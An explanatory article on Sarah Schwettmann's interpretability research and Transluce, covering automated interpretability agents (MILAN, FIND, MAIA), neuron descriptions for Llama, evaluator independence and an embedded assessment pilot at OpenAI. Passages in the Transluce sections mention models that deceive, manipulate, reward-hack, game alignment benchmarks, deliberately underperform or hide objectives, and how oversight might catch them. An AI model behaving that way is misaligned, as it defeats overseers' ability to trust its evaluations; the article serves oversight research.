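# Sarah Schwettmann, automated interpretability agents and Transluce

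## Sarah Schwettmann's career and her case for AI-assisted, independent oversight

Sarah Schwettmann researches interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models and why they produce the outputs they do. She is chief scientist of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab she founded in October 2024 with Jacob Steinhardt, its chief executive and a professor of statistics and computer science at UC Berkeley. Much of her work is based on the idea that people should use AI systems to study other AI systems, because the systems are too large to study by hand. At Transluce, she and Steinhardt also argue that the companies building the models should not be the main judges of whether those models are safe.

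Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very large collections of simple numerical units, called neurons, arranged in layers. For each input, a neuron outputs a number called its activation. "Activation" can also refer to the whole set of numbers across a layer. A neuron in an image model might have a high activation for pictures of dogs and a low one for nearly everything else, though many neurons don't follow such a clear pattern. The model being studied is called the subject model, to distinguish it from any second model that helps study it.

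### From the brain to artificial networks

Schwettmann earned her doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, in 2021 according to MIT News. She held a National Science Foundation fellowship and worked with Josh Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of human thought, and Antonio Torralba, a computer vision researcher. In her profile for MATS, a research mentoring program, she says she studies the representations behind intelligence in "artificial (and previously, biological) neural networks".

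The biological part concerned how people judge the weight of things they see. The brain might work like a video game's physics engine, representing mass and force internally, or it might only recognize patterns of motion. Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher (2019), in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, scanned people with functional MRI while they watched videos of objects whose interactions revealed their mass. The team could decode mass from activity in regions that earlier research had linked to physical intuition, and the decoding carried over when the scenario, material, friction and amount of motion changed. It worked even when the viewers' task was about the objects' color. These results favor the view that the brain represents mass, as a physics engine does.

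*Latent Compass* (Schwettmann, Strobelt and Martino, 2020), a project between art and science, turned to artificial networks. It began from the accounts of people born blind who gained sight through cataract surgery. One of them called a corner lemon-like, because corners "prick" sight as lemons prick the tongue. Prickliness was a real dimension of that person's experience, but nobody would think to list it as a property of images. The tool let users look for such dimensions in an image-generating network. A classifier learned to separate pictures that had the quality a user was after from pictures that lacked it, which gave a direction in the network's internal space. The user could then push an image along that direction. Pushing on the activations of a single layer gave finer control than pushing on the network's input. Researchers now use the term "steering" for changing a model's activations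 to change its output.

After her doctorate, Schwettmann worked at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, with the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. By 2024 she argued that human labor was the bottleneck in interpretability. In a research statement for a program for early-career researchers (MIT EECS, *Sarah Schwettmann*), she wrote that to answer one new question about a model, experts had to make the question precise, form hypotheses, build datasets to test them and refine them based on the results. Few users or providers of models had the resources to do this.

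Her solution was the automated interpretability agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out these steps itself. It writes its hypotheses as code, picks inputs for which rival hypotheses predict different results, observes what the subject model does and revises its hypotheses. This research produced MAIA, an agent for experiments on vision models. Schwettmann's statement is in the first person, but the papers behind it have several authors. In it she also bets that methods built on AI models should improve as the models do, giving the study of AI some chance of keeping up with AI itself, an idea that recurs at Transluce.

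### The founders' letter

Schwettmann and Steinhardt made the case for their lab in *Introducing Transluce*, a letter the lab published on October 23, 2024. They began by saying that companies were putting AI to use faster than any other technology in recent memory, while even experts could not reliably predict how a model would behave after release.

The first half of the argument is about scale. A model's activations amount to megabytes of numbers with no evident meaning, the possible behaviors multiply with every combination of prompts, and the training data is about the size of the internet. Existing methods relied on researchers working by hand, so the founders reasoned that AI agents would have to do much of the work of digesting these sources, explaining them to people and responding to corrections. They compare the human investigator to an explorer in a vast cavern, with teams of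 agents mapping the crevasses. The scale then becomes useful, because it provides more material for training the agents. The founders say this puts them on the right side of "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human insight.

In the second half, the founders argue that companies cannot be the primary judges of their own products' safety, because they have commercial reasons to find them safe. They therefore conclude that the assessment tools should be open, meaning that outsiders can validate, criticize and use them. They proposed that Transluce should first publicly analyze models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download, so that others could find mistakes. Only after that vetting would it go to the leading companies and to governments,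 to bring their internal assessments up to the public standard. Transluce released its first three tools with the letter: a system for describing neurons, an interface called Monitor for looking inside a language model, and investigator agents, which search for inputs that bring out a given behavior.

The two halves depend on each other more than the founders say in the letter. If an AI system writes the analysis, somebody has to check the AI system, and open vetting is the only check the founders propose. But open tools don't give outsiders access to a closed model's internals. A reader who commented on the letter asked how the technology would work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. Any customer can study those models' behavior by sending prompts and reading the replies, but outsiders can read activations only if the company allows it. The terms of that access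 became a practical question for Transluce two years later.

### Closeness to failure

The letter is about understanding models. In a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, published in November 2025, Schwettmann said oversight should cover more than the model itself. Researchers had usually treated oversight as a matter of training models to match human judgments and get tasks right. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, argued that even if a model were perfectly aligned with human preferences, somebody would have to keep measuring how well it was doing after deployment, when it was connected to other software and to people.

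She took the reason from Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in complex systems. One of Cook's principles is that operating without failure requires direct experience of failure. Operators have to know where performance starts to break down, how close they are to that point and which changes bring them closer. For an AI system, this means quickly working out what it might do across a range of situations, and again whenever something changes.

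Schwettmann broke the job into four parts. First, overseers need a precise definition of the behavior, which is hard because people disagree even about what counts as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Docent, Transluce's tool for analyzing records of AI behavior, turns a loose description into a written decision procedure that experts can criticize. Second, overseers need to find situations in which the behavior occurs, and investigator agents search for these. Third, they need to learn which features of a situation matter by varying them one at a time. Fourth, they need to know how often such situations come up in real use.

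An outside lab looks weakest on that last part. A search can show that a model can do something terrible without showing whether it happens to one user in a thousand or one in a billion. Overseers could measure the rate directly with real user data, as Schwettmann said, but the companies hold most of that data. Transluce was building simulated users as an alternative, mainly to compare models with one another. How well such comparisons apply to actual use depends on how realistic the simulations are.

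### Who pays for the independence

The founders faulted the companies for a conflict of interest, and Transluce's own funding raises a similar question. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on November 3, 2026, unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of AI company employees made up 38% of its 2025 revenue, with 6% coming from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees. AI developers themselves gave nothing, so no company could have withdrawn a payment that year over an unwelcome result. Still, Transluce studies both companies' models, and many of these donors presumably have savings that rise and fall with their employer's value. The 38% also leaves out donations from people who had already left an AI developer when they gave.

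Under the policy, Transluce takes no money that would give a funder editorial control or put a line of research off limits. It may sell evaluations to developers but must disclose the payment, and as of the last update it had never done a paid evaluation. It holds no equity in AI developers. Staff, board members and contractors must report possible conflicts of interest before they work on an evaluation meant for public accountability. Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one directly or through a spouse or dependent, may not evaluate that developer's systems. Published findings include a note on any funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees.

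In an undated appeal on the funding site Manifund, Transluce said earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding. It argued that donations let it put the public interest first "even when commercial incentives diverge". That argument is reasonable for donations in general, but weaker when the donors' own incentives are tied to the companies.

Transluce wrote its policy to fit AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum issued on December 4, 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, a network of evaluation organizations. Under AEF-1, the company under evaluation may not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and publish its rules for handling them and for reporting the flaws it finds. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce gives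 developers advance warning of serious flaws where that is likely to reduce harm, but remains free to publish.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard has many gaps. Its employment check covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the company being evaluated or a direct competitor, so it misses a job that ended last month or a pending offer. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a coauthor of Transluce's 2026 mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o, had earlier consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to the document OpenAI published on that model's safety. Transluce's own policy is stricter than this clause of AEF-1 because it also covers financial interests and family. But its rule on who must step aside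 also applies only to current conflicts, so past consulting would lead at most to a report and a judgment call.

An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticizes the whole network of evaluators, in which money and staff circulate among AI companies, charities and the groups that assess the companies. For instance, a board member of METR, another evaluation nonprofit, was once a founding advisor to Transluce. Bak-Coleman says the problem lies in this structure and not in anyone's intentions, and asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. The post's test, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the findings less after learning the details. By that test, Transluce does well on its ties to the companies themselves but less well on its ties to the people who work for them, so a reader could reasonably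 discount its findings on Anthropic or OpenAI somewhat.

### Six weeks inside OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the commitment as "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment. On September 18 an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), set out what would make such arrangements credible. Schwettmann and Steinhardt both signed in a personal capacity, alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter has five conditions:

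1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company admits several organizations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish methods, findings and terms, subject only to time-limited redaction for a short list of reasons, and can speak freely to the company's board.
4. Companies cannot retaliate, in court or through funding, over unflattering conclusions.
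5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

Eight weeks later, Transluce announced a first trial. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated November 13, 2026, describes six weeks of on-site work starting in early December. Transluce's staff are to assess how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is graded). They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read the models' raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. They can also see selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

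The pilot meets the letter's conditions on money. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to that committee. Other terms fall short of the letter's conditions. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on every request for further access. It can ask for redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a much looser category than the letter's terms allow. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to examine. Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

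Transluce itself wrote that the access "is not comparable" to an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on November 16 that three other organizations had similar pilots: Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire, which will analyze model internals. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, was more critical. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that only two of the four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for choosing good partners and for acting voluntarily, but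 held, rightly it seems, that the program did not meet the pledge its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made in September. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not yet settled the terms.

### Training to the test

Even with perfect access and clean funding, Transluce would face an objection that one reader raised under the founders' letter: the public "will Goodhart any metric you hand over to it". Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If Transluce publishes its tests, a lab can train its next model until it passes, and passing is then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. The commenter noted that if the tests are instead private and run as a service, whoever runs them can count how many attempts a lab made. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies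 report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

The founders do not directly answer this objection in their letter. They promise open vetting, feedback and revision, which would help outsiders notice that a test is outdated but would not stop a lab from training on it. Schwettmann's talk contains a partial answer, although she did not present it as one. New situations generated by an investigator agent are harder to memorize than a fixed list of questions, and with continual measurement no single result is conclusive. But she also suggested that developers could use the measurements to build better reward signals for training. This is a sensible way to fix failures, but it is also the process the objection describes, so a developer who did this would need new tests from a source not used in training to find out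 whether the fix was real.

In his February 2026 essay *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, Steinhardt argues for public measurement, citing the satellites and infrared imaging that exposed methane leaks from oil and gas operations and allowed the European Union to demand verified standards. Unlike methane leaks, AI models can learn what is being measured and game it. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) addresses this problem more directly. It proposes an oversight assistant, an AI system trained on large numbers of experiments on a subject model, which would answer people's questions about that model in a way they could justifiably trust. They could ask, for example, whether the model deliberately underperforms in some situations or has an objective it would not admit to. An assistant that could answer such questions would make gaming much harder to hide, but as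 of July 2026 it was a research plan.

The OpenAI pilot, by contrast, examines the quality of the tests themselves. Transcripts from past training runs are a good place to look for signs that a model has learned to pass a test without learning the behavior being tested. How much of this Transluce can establish in six weeks will depend on which runs and evaluations OpenAI selects.

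## Describing and testing the parts of vision models: MILAN, FIND and MAIA

Schwettmann's case for automation grew out of research on image models at MIT, where at first people did all the describing. With *Latent Compass*, a user searched an image generator for one quality at a time. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) used a GAN (generative adversarial network), which turns a list of random numbers into an image. They instead began by producing directions through the GAN's latent space, the space of all such lists, and then asked people what each direction changed in the images.

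The team computed 1,280 directions. They chose most of them to change one of the network's layers as little as possible, which kept the changes in the images small enough to describe. Annotators wrote 5,120 descriptions of these changes, for example that a street had become livelier and more colorful. Most directions changed several things at once, so the team assumed that the direction for a phrase is roughly the sum of the directions for its words, and used regression to work out one direction per word. When they applied a word's direction to new images, people picked the right change out of four 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The figure fell to 39% when the new image showed a different type of scene from the one the annotators had described. Paid annotators supplied all of these labels, so labeling another network meant hiring annotators again.

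### MILAN: from exemplars to a sentence

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced MILAN, a system that automatically writes a phrase describing what activates a neuron. Earlier methods chose labels from a fixed list of concepts, so they could not identify anything missing from the list. MILAN starts from a neuron's exemplars, the 15 images that activate the neuron most strongly, and masks everything except the regions where activation is high. For one neuron, these regions were patches of grass near animals, and grass without animals did not activate it.

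A description can be true of the exemplars and still useless, since "animals" would fit a great many neurons. MILAN therefore looks for the description *d* with the highest score:

score(*d*) = log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*)

Here *E* is the set of exemplars, *p*(*d* | *E*) is the probability that a person looking at those regions would describe them as *d*, and *p*(*d*) is the probability that a person would use *d* for any neuron. Subtracting the *p*(*d*) term penalizes generic descriptions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 1 the score is the pointwise mutual information between description and exemplars, which measures how much more likely the description becomes once a person has seen the exemplars. That setting gave clumsy phrases because it also penalizes words like "the". The team therefore used λ = 0.2 and scored only 50 candidates that already fitted the exemplars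 well.

For example, suppose people would describe a neuron's exemplars as "animals" with probability 0.02 and as "grass near animals" with probability 0.01, but across all neurons would use "animals" for one in 100 and "grass near animals" for one in 10,000. An ordinary captioning system would choose "animals". With λ = 0.2, the scores are about −2.99 for "animals" and −2.76 for "grass near animals", so MILAN chooses the more specific phrase.

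Both probabilities come from models that the team trained on human descriptions. Three people described each of about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models. On networks left out of the training data, MILAN's descriptions matched people's more closely than those of two methods that rely on a fixed list of concepts. MILAN did worse on unfamiliar material, for example writing "noodle dishes" where a person had listed yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. In *CoSy*, a study of how to evaluate neuron descriptions, Kopf and colleagues (2024) note that relying on a purpose-built dataset limits MILAN on other tasks.

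Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to partly repair a model. They trained a classifier on ten kinds of object, with the correct name printed in the corner of half the training images. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test images with random names printed on them, compared with 69.9% on ordinary images. Using the descriptions, they identified 300 text-related neurons among 1,024, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. They had used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting, and without doing so the gain was 3.1 points. In an audit of models trained on photographs with blurred faces, MILAN still found 142 neurons that responded to faces, compared with 213 in models trained on the originals.

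However, MILAN does not test its descriptions. If the top 15 images for a neuron all contain both grass and animals, the procedure can't determine whether the neuron activates only when both are present.

### FIND: functions with known answers

Checking a description requires the right answer, and for neurons in trained networks nobody has it. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, got around this by writing the functions themselves. An interpretability method can feed inputs to a function and see the outputs, but cannot see the code. It has to work out what the function does, and the researchers compare its answer with the code. The benchmark has more than 2,000 functions:

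- 1,000 work on numbers. They include straight lines and sine waves, some with added noise or with random values over part of their range.
- 1,000 work on strings of text, for example by reversing a word and then replacing a letter.
- The rest imitate components of a language model. Of these, 140 rate how closely a word relates to a concept such as "plants and botany" and 60 respond to either of two concepts. Others map facts, such as a country to its capital, sometimes with a planted exception for one continent. A language model, Vicuna-13B, plays these parts by following hidden instructions.

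The same paper introduced the automated interpretability agent, which in this case experiments by calling a function on inputs it chooses. In one run, the function's hidden concept was road transport. GPT-4 began with six ordinary words, of which only "car" scored high. It then found that buses and motorcycles also scored high, while boats, airplanes and helicopters scored close to zero, and concluded that the function detected ground vehicles.

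For functions on numbers and strings, the agent also had to write code. The researchers counted a numeric answer as correct if its squared error was under a tenth of the function's mean square, and a string answer if it matched exactly on test inputs. To score descriptions in words, they gave a second language model the description and three examples of inputs and outputs, only one of them from the true function, and asked it to pick the match, which it could do a third of the time by guessing.

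GPT-4 was the best agent, but by the paper's count it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code was right for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. Its verbal descriptions of the string functions passed 82% of the time, so the verbal test is much easier to pass than the code test. One numeric function's output dropped from 9.7 to 0.7 as its input rose from about 4 to about 8. The agent had the values showing this but reported a drop between −6 and 0. Agents also tended to miss planted exceptions that covered only a small part of a function's range. In a real model, such an exception could be a bias affecting one group of people.

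The agents also searched too narrowly. They began with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that detects arachnids. When the researchers gave GPT-4 ten examples to start with, two of them relevant, its score on single and combined concepts rose from 56% to 89%. But GPT-4 also scored 89% with the examples alone, without running any experiments. Experiments did help on factual functions, where GPT-4 scored 74% with examples alone, 78% with experiments alone and 92% with both.

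### MAIA: experiments on neurons

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, combines the two methods. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which is built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. Tamar Rott Shaham, then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, and Schwettmann led the work jointly. MAIA writes short Python programs that call tools to find a neuron's exemplars in a large photo collection, generate images from text, edit images and record results.

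MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. The neuron's exemplar images showed people in formal clothes, with close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible causes, then generated and edited images to test each one separately. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face raised the neuron's activation. Because the face itself had not changed, the evidence favored a label about neckwear over one about chins or expressions. MAIA can also test whether a label should be broader by putting the same object in different settings, such as a bow tie on a pet and on a child. It continues testing until it settles on a description and a short label, joining concepts with "OR" if the neuron responds to several.

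To test the labels on real neurons, the team generated new images that should activate a neuron if its label were right, along with unrelated images, and measured the neuron's activations on both. MAIA's labels beat MILAN's on average in all three vision models tested. MAIA's advantage over one-pass labeling in general is less clear, because the one-pass method CLIP-Dissect came close to it on two of the models, with average activations of 3.37 against MAIA's 3.50 and 3.36 against 3.41, and fell far behind only on the third.

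The team also built 85 synthetic neurons from image-recognition software, so they knew what each one detected. Some detected a single concept, some detected either of two, and some detected a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges compared pairs of labels with the true label. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of trials, and to a human expert's in 53%. The experts had the same tools as MAIA but labeled only a quarter of the neurons.

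The 53% figure may overstate MAIA's performance. Judges preferred the experts' labels to MILAN's in 83% of trials, a wider margin than MAIA had over MILAN. In another experiment, people read a description of a real neuron and had to pick which of four sets of images activated it. In all three models, they succeeded more often with the experts' descriptions than with MAIA's, and the widest gap was 81% to 67%. MAIA was clearly better than MILAN and close to the experts on simple concepts, but behind them on real neurons.

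### Sorting dogs from backgrounds

A more practical test used a classifier for four dog breeds. In the training images, each breed appeared against its own kind of background, so the classifier could learn to recognize the background instead of the dog. In the test images, the pairings were different. The team used a statistical method to pick the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in the last layer. MAIA then ran experiments on each and kept the 22 it classified as responding to a breed regardless of background. The team fitted a new classifier to those 22 neurons, using only the original, unbalanced images.

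| Selection method | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 512 | 0.731 |
| Statistical, unbalanced data | 50 | 0.779 |
| Statistical, unbalanced data | 22 | 0.757 |
| MILAN's descriptions | 23 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4V's descriptions of exemplars | 23 | 0.690 |
| MAIA's experiments | 22 | 0.837 |
| Statistical, balanced data | 22 | 0.865 |

The row for GPT-4V's descriptions gives the most informative comparison. GPT-4V, the model underlying MAIA, did worse than no selection when it only described exemplars, and much better when it could experiment. MAIA also recovered most of the benefit of balanced data without using any. However, the test used a single dataset of computer-generated images, and MAIA's image tools can probably imitate generated dogs more easily than photographed ones.

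### Where MAIA went wrong

In one case, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more strongly than any exemplar had, then stopped experimenting and gave a label that fitted that single picture. The team called this confirmation bias, and also warned that MAIA drew conclusions from small samples. They had tried to limit the bias by letting MAIA ask a new copy of GPT-4V, which had not been shown the hypotheses, to describe the results. MAIA's instructions may have made the bias worse, because under them it was to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in earlier experiments, which rewards the search for one extreme image.

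The image tools were also unreliable. The editor sometimes failed to remove an object or removed the wrong one, so the team told MAIA to request replacements instead, such as a plain shirt in place of a bow tie. Labels improved when the team switched to a better image generator, DALL-E 3, which suggests that the tools were limiting MAIA's performance. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA's explanations do not formally verify how a system performs, so a bias may exist even if MAIA looks for it and finds none.

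Steinhardt, who did not work on the project, told MIT CSAIL that scaling up such methods could be one of the most important ways to oversee AI safely.

### Does a description explain anything?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) raised the harder problem that a neuron's description can be inaccurate even when it has a high confidence score. They sampled 300 of the highest-scoring descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the words its description covered, and the description covered 50% of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron described as responding to days of the week did not activate on "Thursday" in a test sentence. The problem also bears on Transluce's later descriptions of neurons in the language model Llama 3.1.

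The confidence scores had not reflected this because they were based on ten text samples per neuron, five with top activations and five random. If a neuron activates on "2000" but its description says "2000 and 2001", the mistake almost never shows up, because random text rarely contains "2001".

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model relied on the neurons when using the concepts named in their descriptions. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" but set a neuron to the activation it had when the year was 2000. If the neuron represented the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, sets of neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer no more often than randomly chosen sets. They found no task on which a single neuron was enough to change the answer.

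MAIA addresses part of this criticism. By editing an image, it can show that a bow tie causes a neuron to activate, which exemplars alone cannot show. But when MAIA labels a neuron, it never changes the neuron's activation to see the effect on the model's output, so the label doesn't show what the neuron contributes to that output. The dog-breed experiment comes closer to showing this, although it concerns a group of neurons and a refitted classifier. The deletion of 13 text neurons in the MILAN paper is more direct evidence of what neurons contribute, even though MILAN itself runs no experiments.

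Huang and colleagues also doubted that ordinary language is precise enough to describe the parts of a model. A description like "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" leaves unclear which years count, so they suggested using a programming language instead. FIND had asked for code, and GPT-4 did worst at writing it.

### Later agents

These results date from 2022 to 2024. Later agents run on much stronger models and check their conclusions more carefully. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent built by several of the same MIT researchers, but without Schwettmann. It addresses MAIA's tendency to stop too early by testing each conclusion on new images with and without the feature it has named. If the two groups' scores do not differ enough, SAIA starts another round, up to a limit of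 ten.

The team tested SAIA on 130 models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that works best on beaches. SAIA predicted the models' behavior better than a MAIA-style agent did, and better than the best of ten such agents. That measure closely resembles the check SAIA uses to decide when to stop, so it favors SAIA somewhat. SAIA's advantage was smaller when a language model compared the descriptions with the true answers, preferring SAIA's about 60% of the time for strong dependencies. The team also tested five models that needed two features together and five for which either feature was enough. SAIA found both features in 80% of cases for the first kind, and the MAIA-style agent in none. For the second kind, SAIA found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. On widely used models, SAIA found that CLIP recognizes teachers partly by their classrooms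 and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

Other groups have applied the same loop to language models. They usually study features, which a second network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations of many neurons, because a feature is more likely than a single neuron to have one meaning. *SAGE* (2025) tests and refines several explanations of a feature at once. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) cites MAIA as a forerunner. Its agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched texts that should not, then revises its explanation based on the results. One feature was first labeled as being about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responded mainly to informal French.

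They report that a revised explanation ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model running the agent. But they compared each original with up to four revisions. If all five explanations were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time, so these percentages are weak evidence about whether revising helps. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first for 37% of features, more than the 20% expected if all five were equally good.

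*From Input to Output* (2026) explains both which texts activate a feature and what the feature promotes in the model's output, which MAIA's labels leave open. When MAIA's developers tried an open model, LLaVA-Next, in 2024, it often wrote code that would not run and sometimes made up results. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA, in a compact version designed for models that researchers can run on their own machines, with up to 25 rounds of experiments per concept.

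As the agents improve, they become harder to evaluate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines a system that explains what a model's components do in particular tasks. The system looked competitive with human experts on six tasks from the literature, but the experts' explanations could be subjective or incomplete, and comparing only the final answers hid how the system had reached them. The system might also have memorized or guessed the published findings. FIND avoids most of these problems because the code of its functions gives the correct answers, but any function a researcher can write down is simpler than much of what a trained network does. *Pitfalls* proposes a test that works on real models, based on whether components are interchangeable. It evaluates explanations against the model's own behavior, without needing an expert's answer.

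## Reading the internals of language models: neuron descriptions, Monitor and trained decoders

MAIA's experiments could show what activated a neuron, but not how the neuron then affected the model's output. Schwettmann had studied neurons' effects on output a year earlier, in a language model. She and Neil Chowdhury jointly led *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury et al., 2023), which examined how a model trained only on text can write captions for pictures.

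In 1688, William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a blind person who gained sight would recognize by eye the objects they knew by touch. Schwettmann and her colleagues began with this question and tested a machine version of it. They joined BEIT, a network trained only on images, to GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights trained only on text. A single layer between the two, the only part trained on images and captions together, turned each image into 196 vectors (lists of numbers), one for each patch. GPT-J received these vectors where it would normally receive tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read and write.

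The team tested whether the connecting layer was already translating images into words, for example by turning an image patch of a horse into something close to the word "horse". They looked up the tokens nearest to the layer's output vectors, and these fitted the images no better than the tokens nearest to random vectors did. The translation therefore had to happen inside GPT-J.

To find the neurons responsible, the team took the first noun in GPT-J's caption and gave every neuron a score:

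*g* = *Z* × ∂*y*/∂*Z*

Here *Z* is the neuron's value after GPT-J processes the image, and *y* is the noun's score before GPT-J converts scores into probabilities. The derivative measures how much *y* changes when *Z* changes slightly, so *g* roughly estimates how much the neuron adds to the noun's score. The team then found which words each neuron promotes by passing its output weights through GPT-J's final step, which turns vectors into word probabilities. One neuron in layer 14 responded to horses in images and promoted "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". About half of the high-scoring neurons were less readable because too few of their top tokens were English words.

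Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, cut the noun's probability by 80% on average, while switching off as many random neurons in the same layers barely changed it. Some drop was expected, since the team had ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on that noun, but the large difference shows that a small part of the network has most of the influence on it. The result gives little information about any one neuron's importance, and it comes from a single captioning model.

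### A description for every neuron in Llama

This method starts from one word in one caption, whereas Transluce wanted to have a description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with public weights, before anyone asked a question. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* had reported using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, but most of the descriptions scored poorly, and GPT-4 did worse than people.

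Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, kept OpenAI's basic design and improved most of the parts. Dami Choi is the first of the six authors. Schwettmann is the last, and the two of them are the paper's contacts. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Collect exemplars.** From a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text, the team takes the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly. Llama's neurons can also have negative activations, so each neuron gets a second set of exemplars for its lowest values.
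2. **Sample candidate descriptions.** A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads 10 to 20 exemplars with the most activating tokens marked and writes a description. It does this many times, with different exemplars in the prompt.
3. **Predict activations.** A second model, the simulator, sees only a description and some new text. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token, from 0 to 10.
4. **Score the match.** The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations on 25 new excerpts, 20 with high activations and 5 chosen at random. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.
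5. **Train a describer on the winners.** The team fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. The new describer needs fewer attempts to reach the same quality.

Sampling many candidates matters because most can be useless. For one neuron in Llama's last layer, four of five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.28, including one about "technical information or official documentation". The fifth, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

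The team described all 458,752 neurons for about $21,000, or 4.6 cents each. On a random sample of 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert was one of the authors and the best of four people who had tried the task, and could revise descriptions after seeing their scores. But the expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron while the describer wrote 25, so some of the machine's advantage came from having more attempts. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, which could have favored them. With a larger simulator without that training, the scores fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. OpenAI's descriptions had averaged 0.15, though for a different model and different text.

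These scores do not rule out the problem that Huang, Geiger and colleagues had criticized in the OpenAI method, because this test also includes only five random excerpts. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions mostly cover the top of each neuron's activation range, and that some behaviors depend on lower activations. They add that the simulator might learn to give higher scores to descriptions that people find harder to understand.

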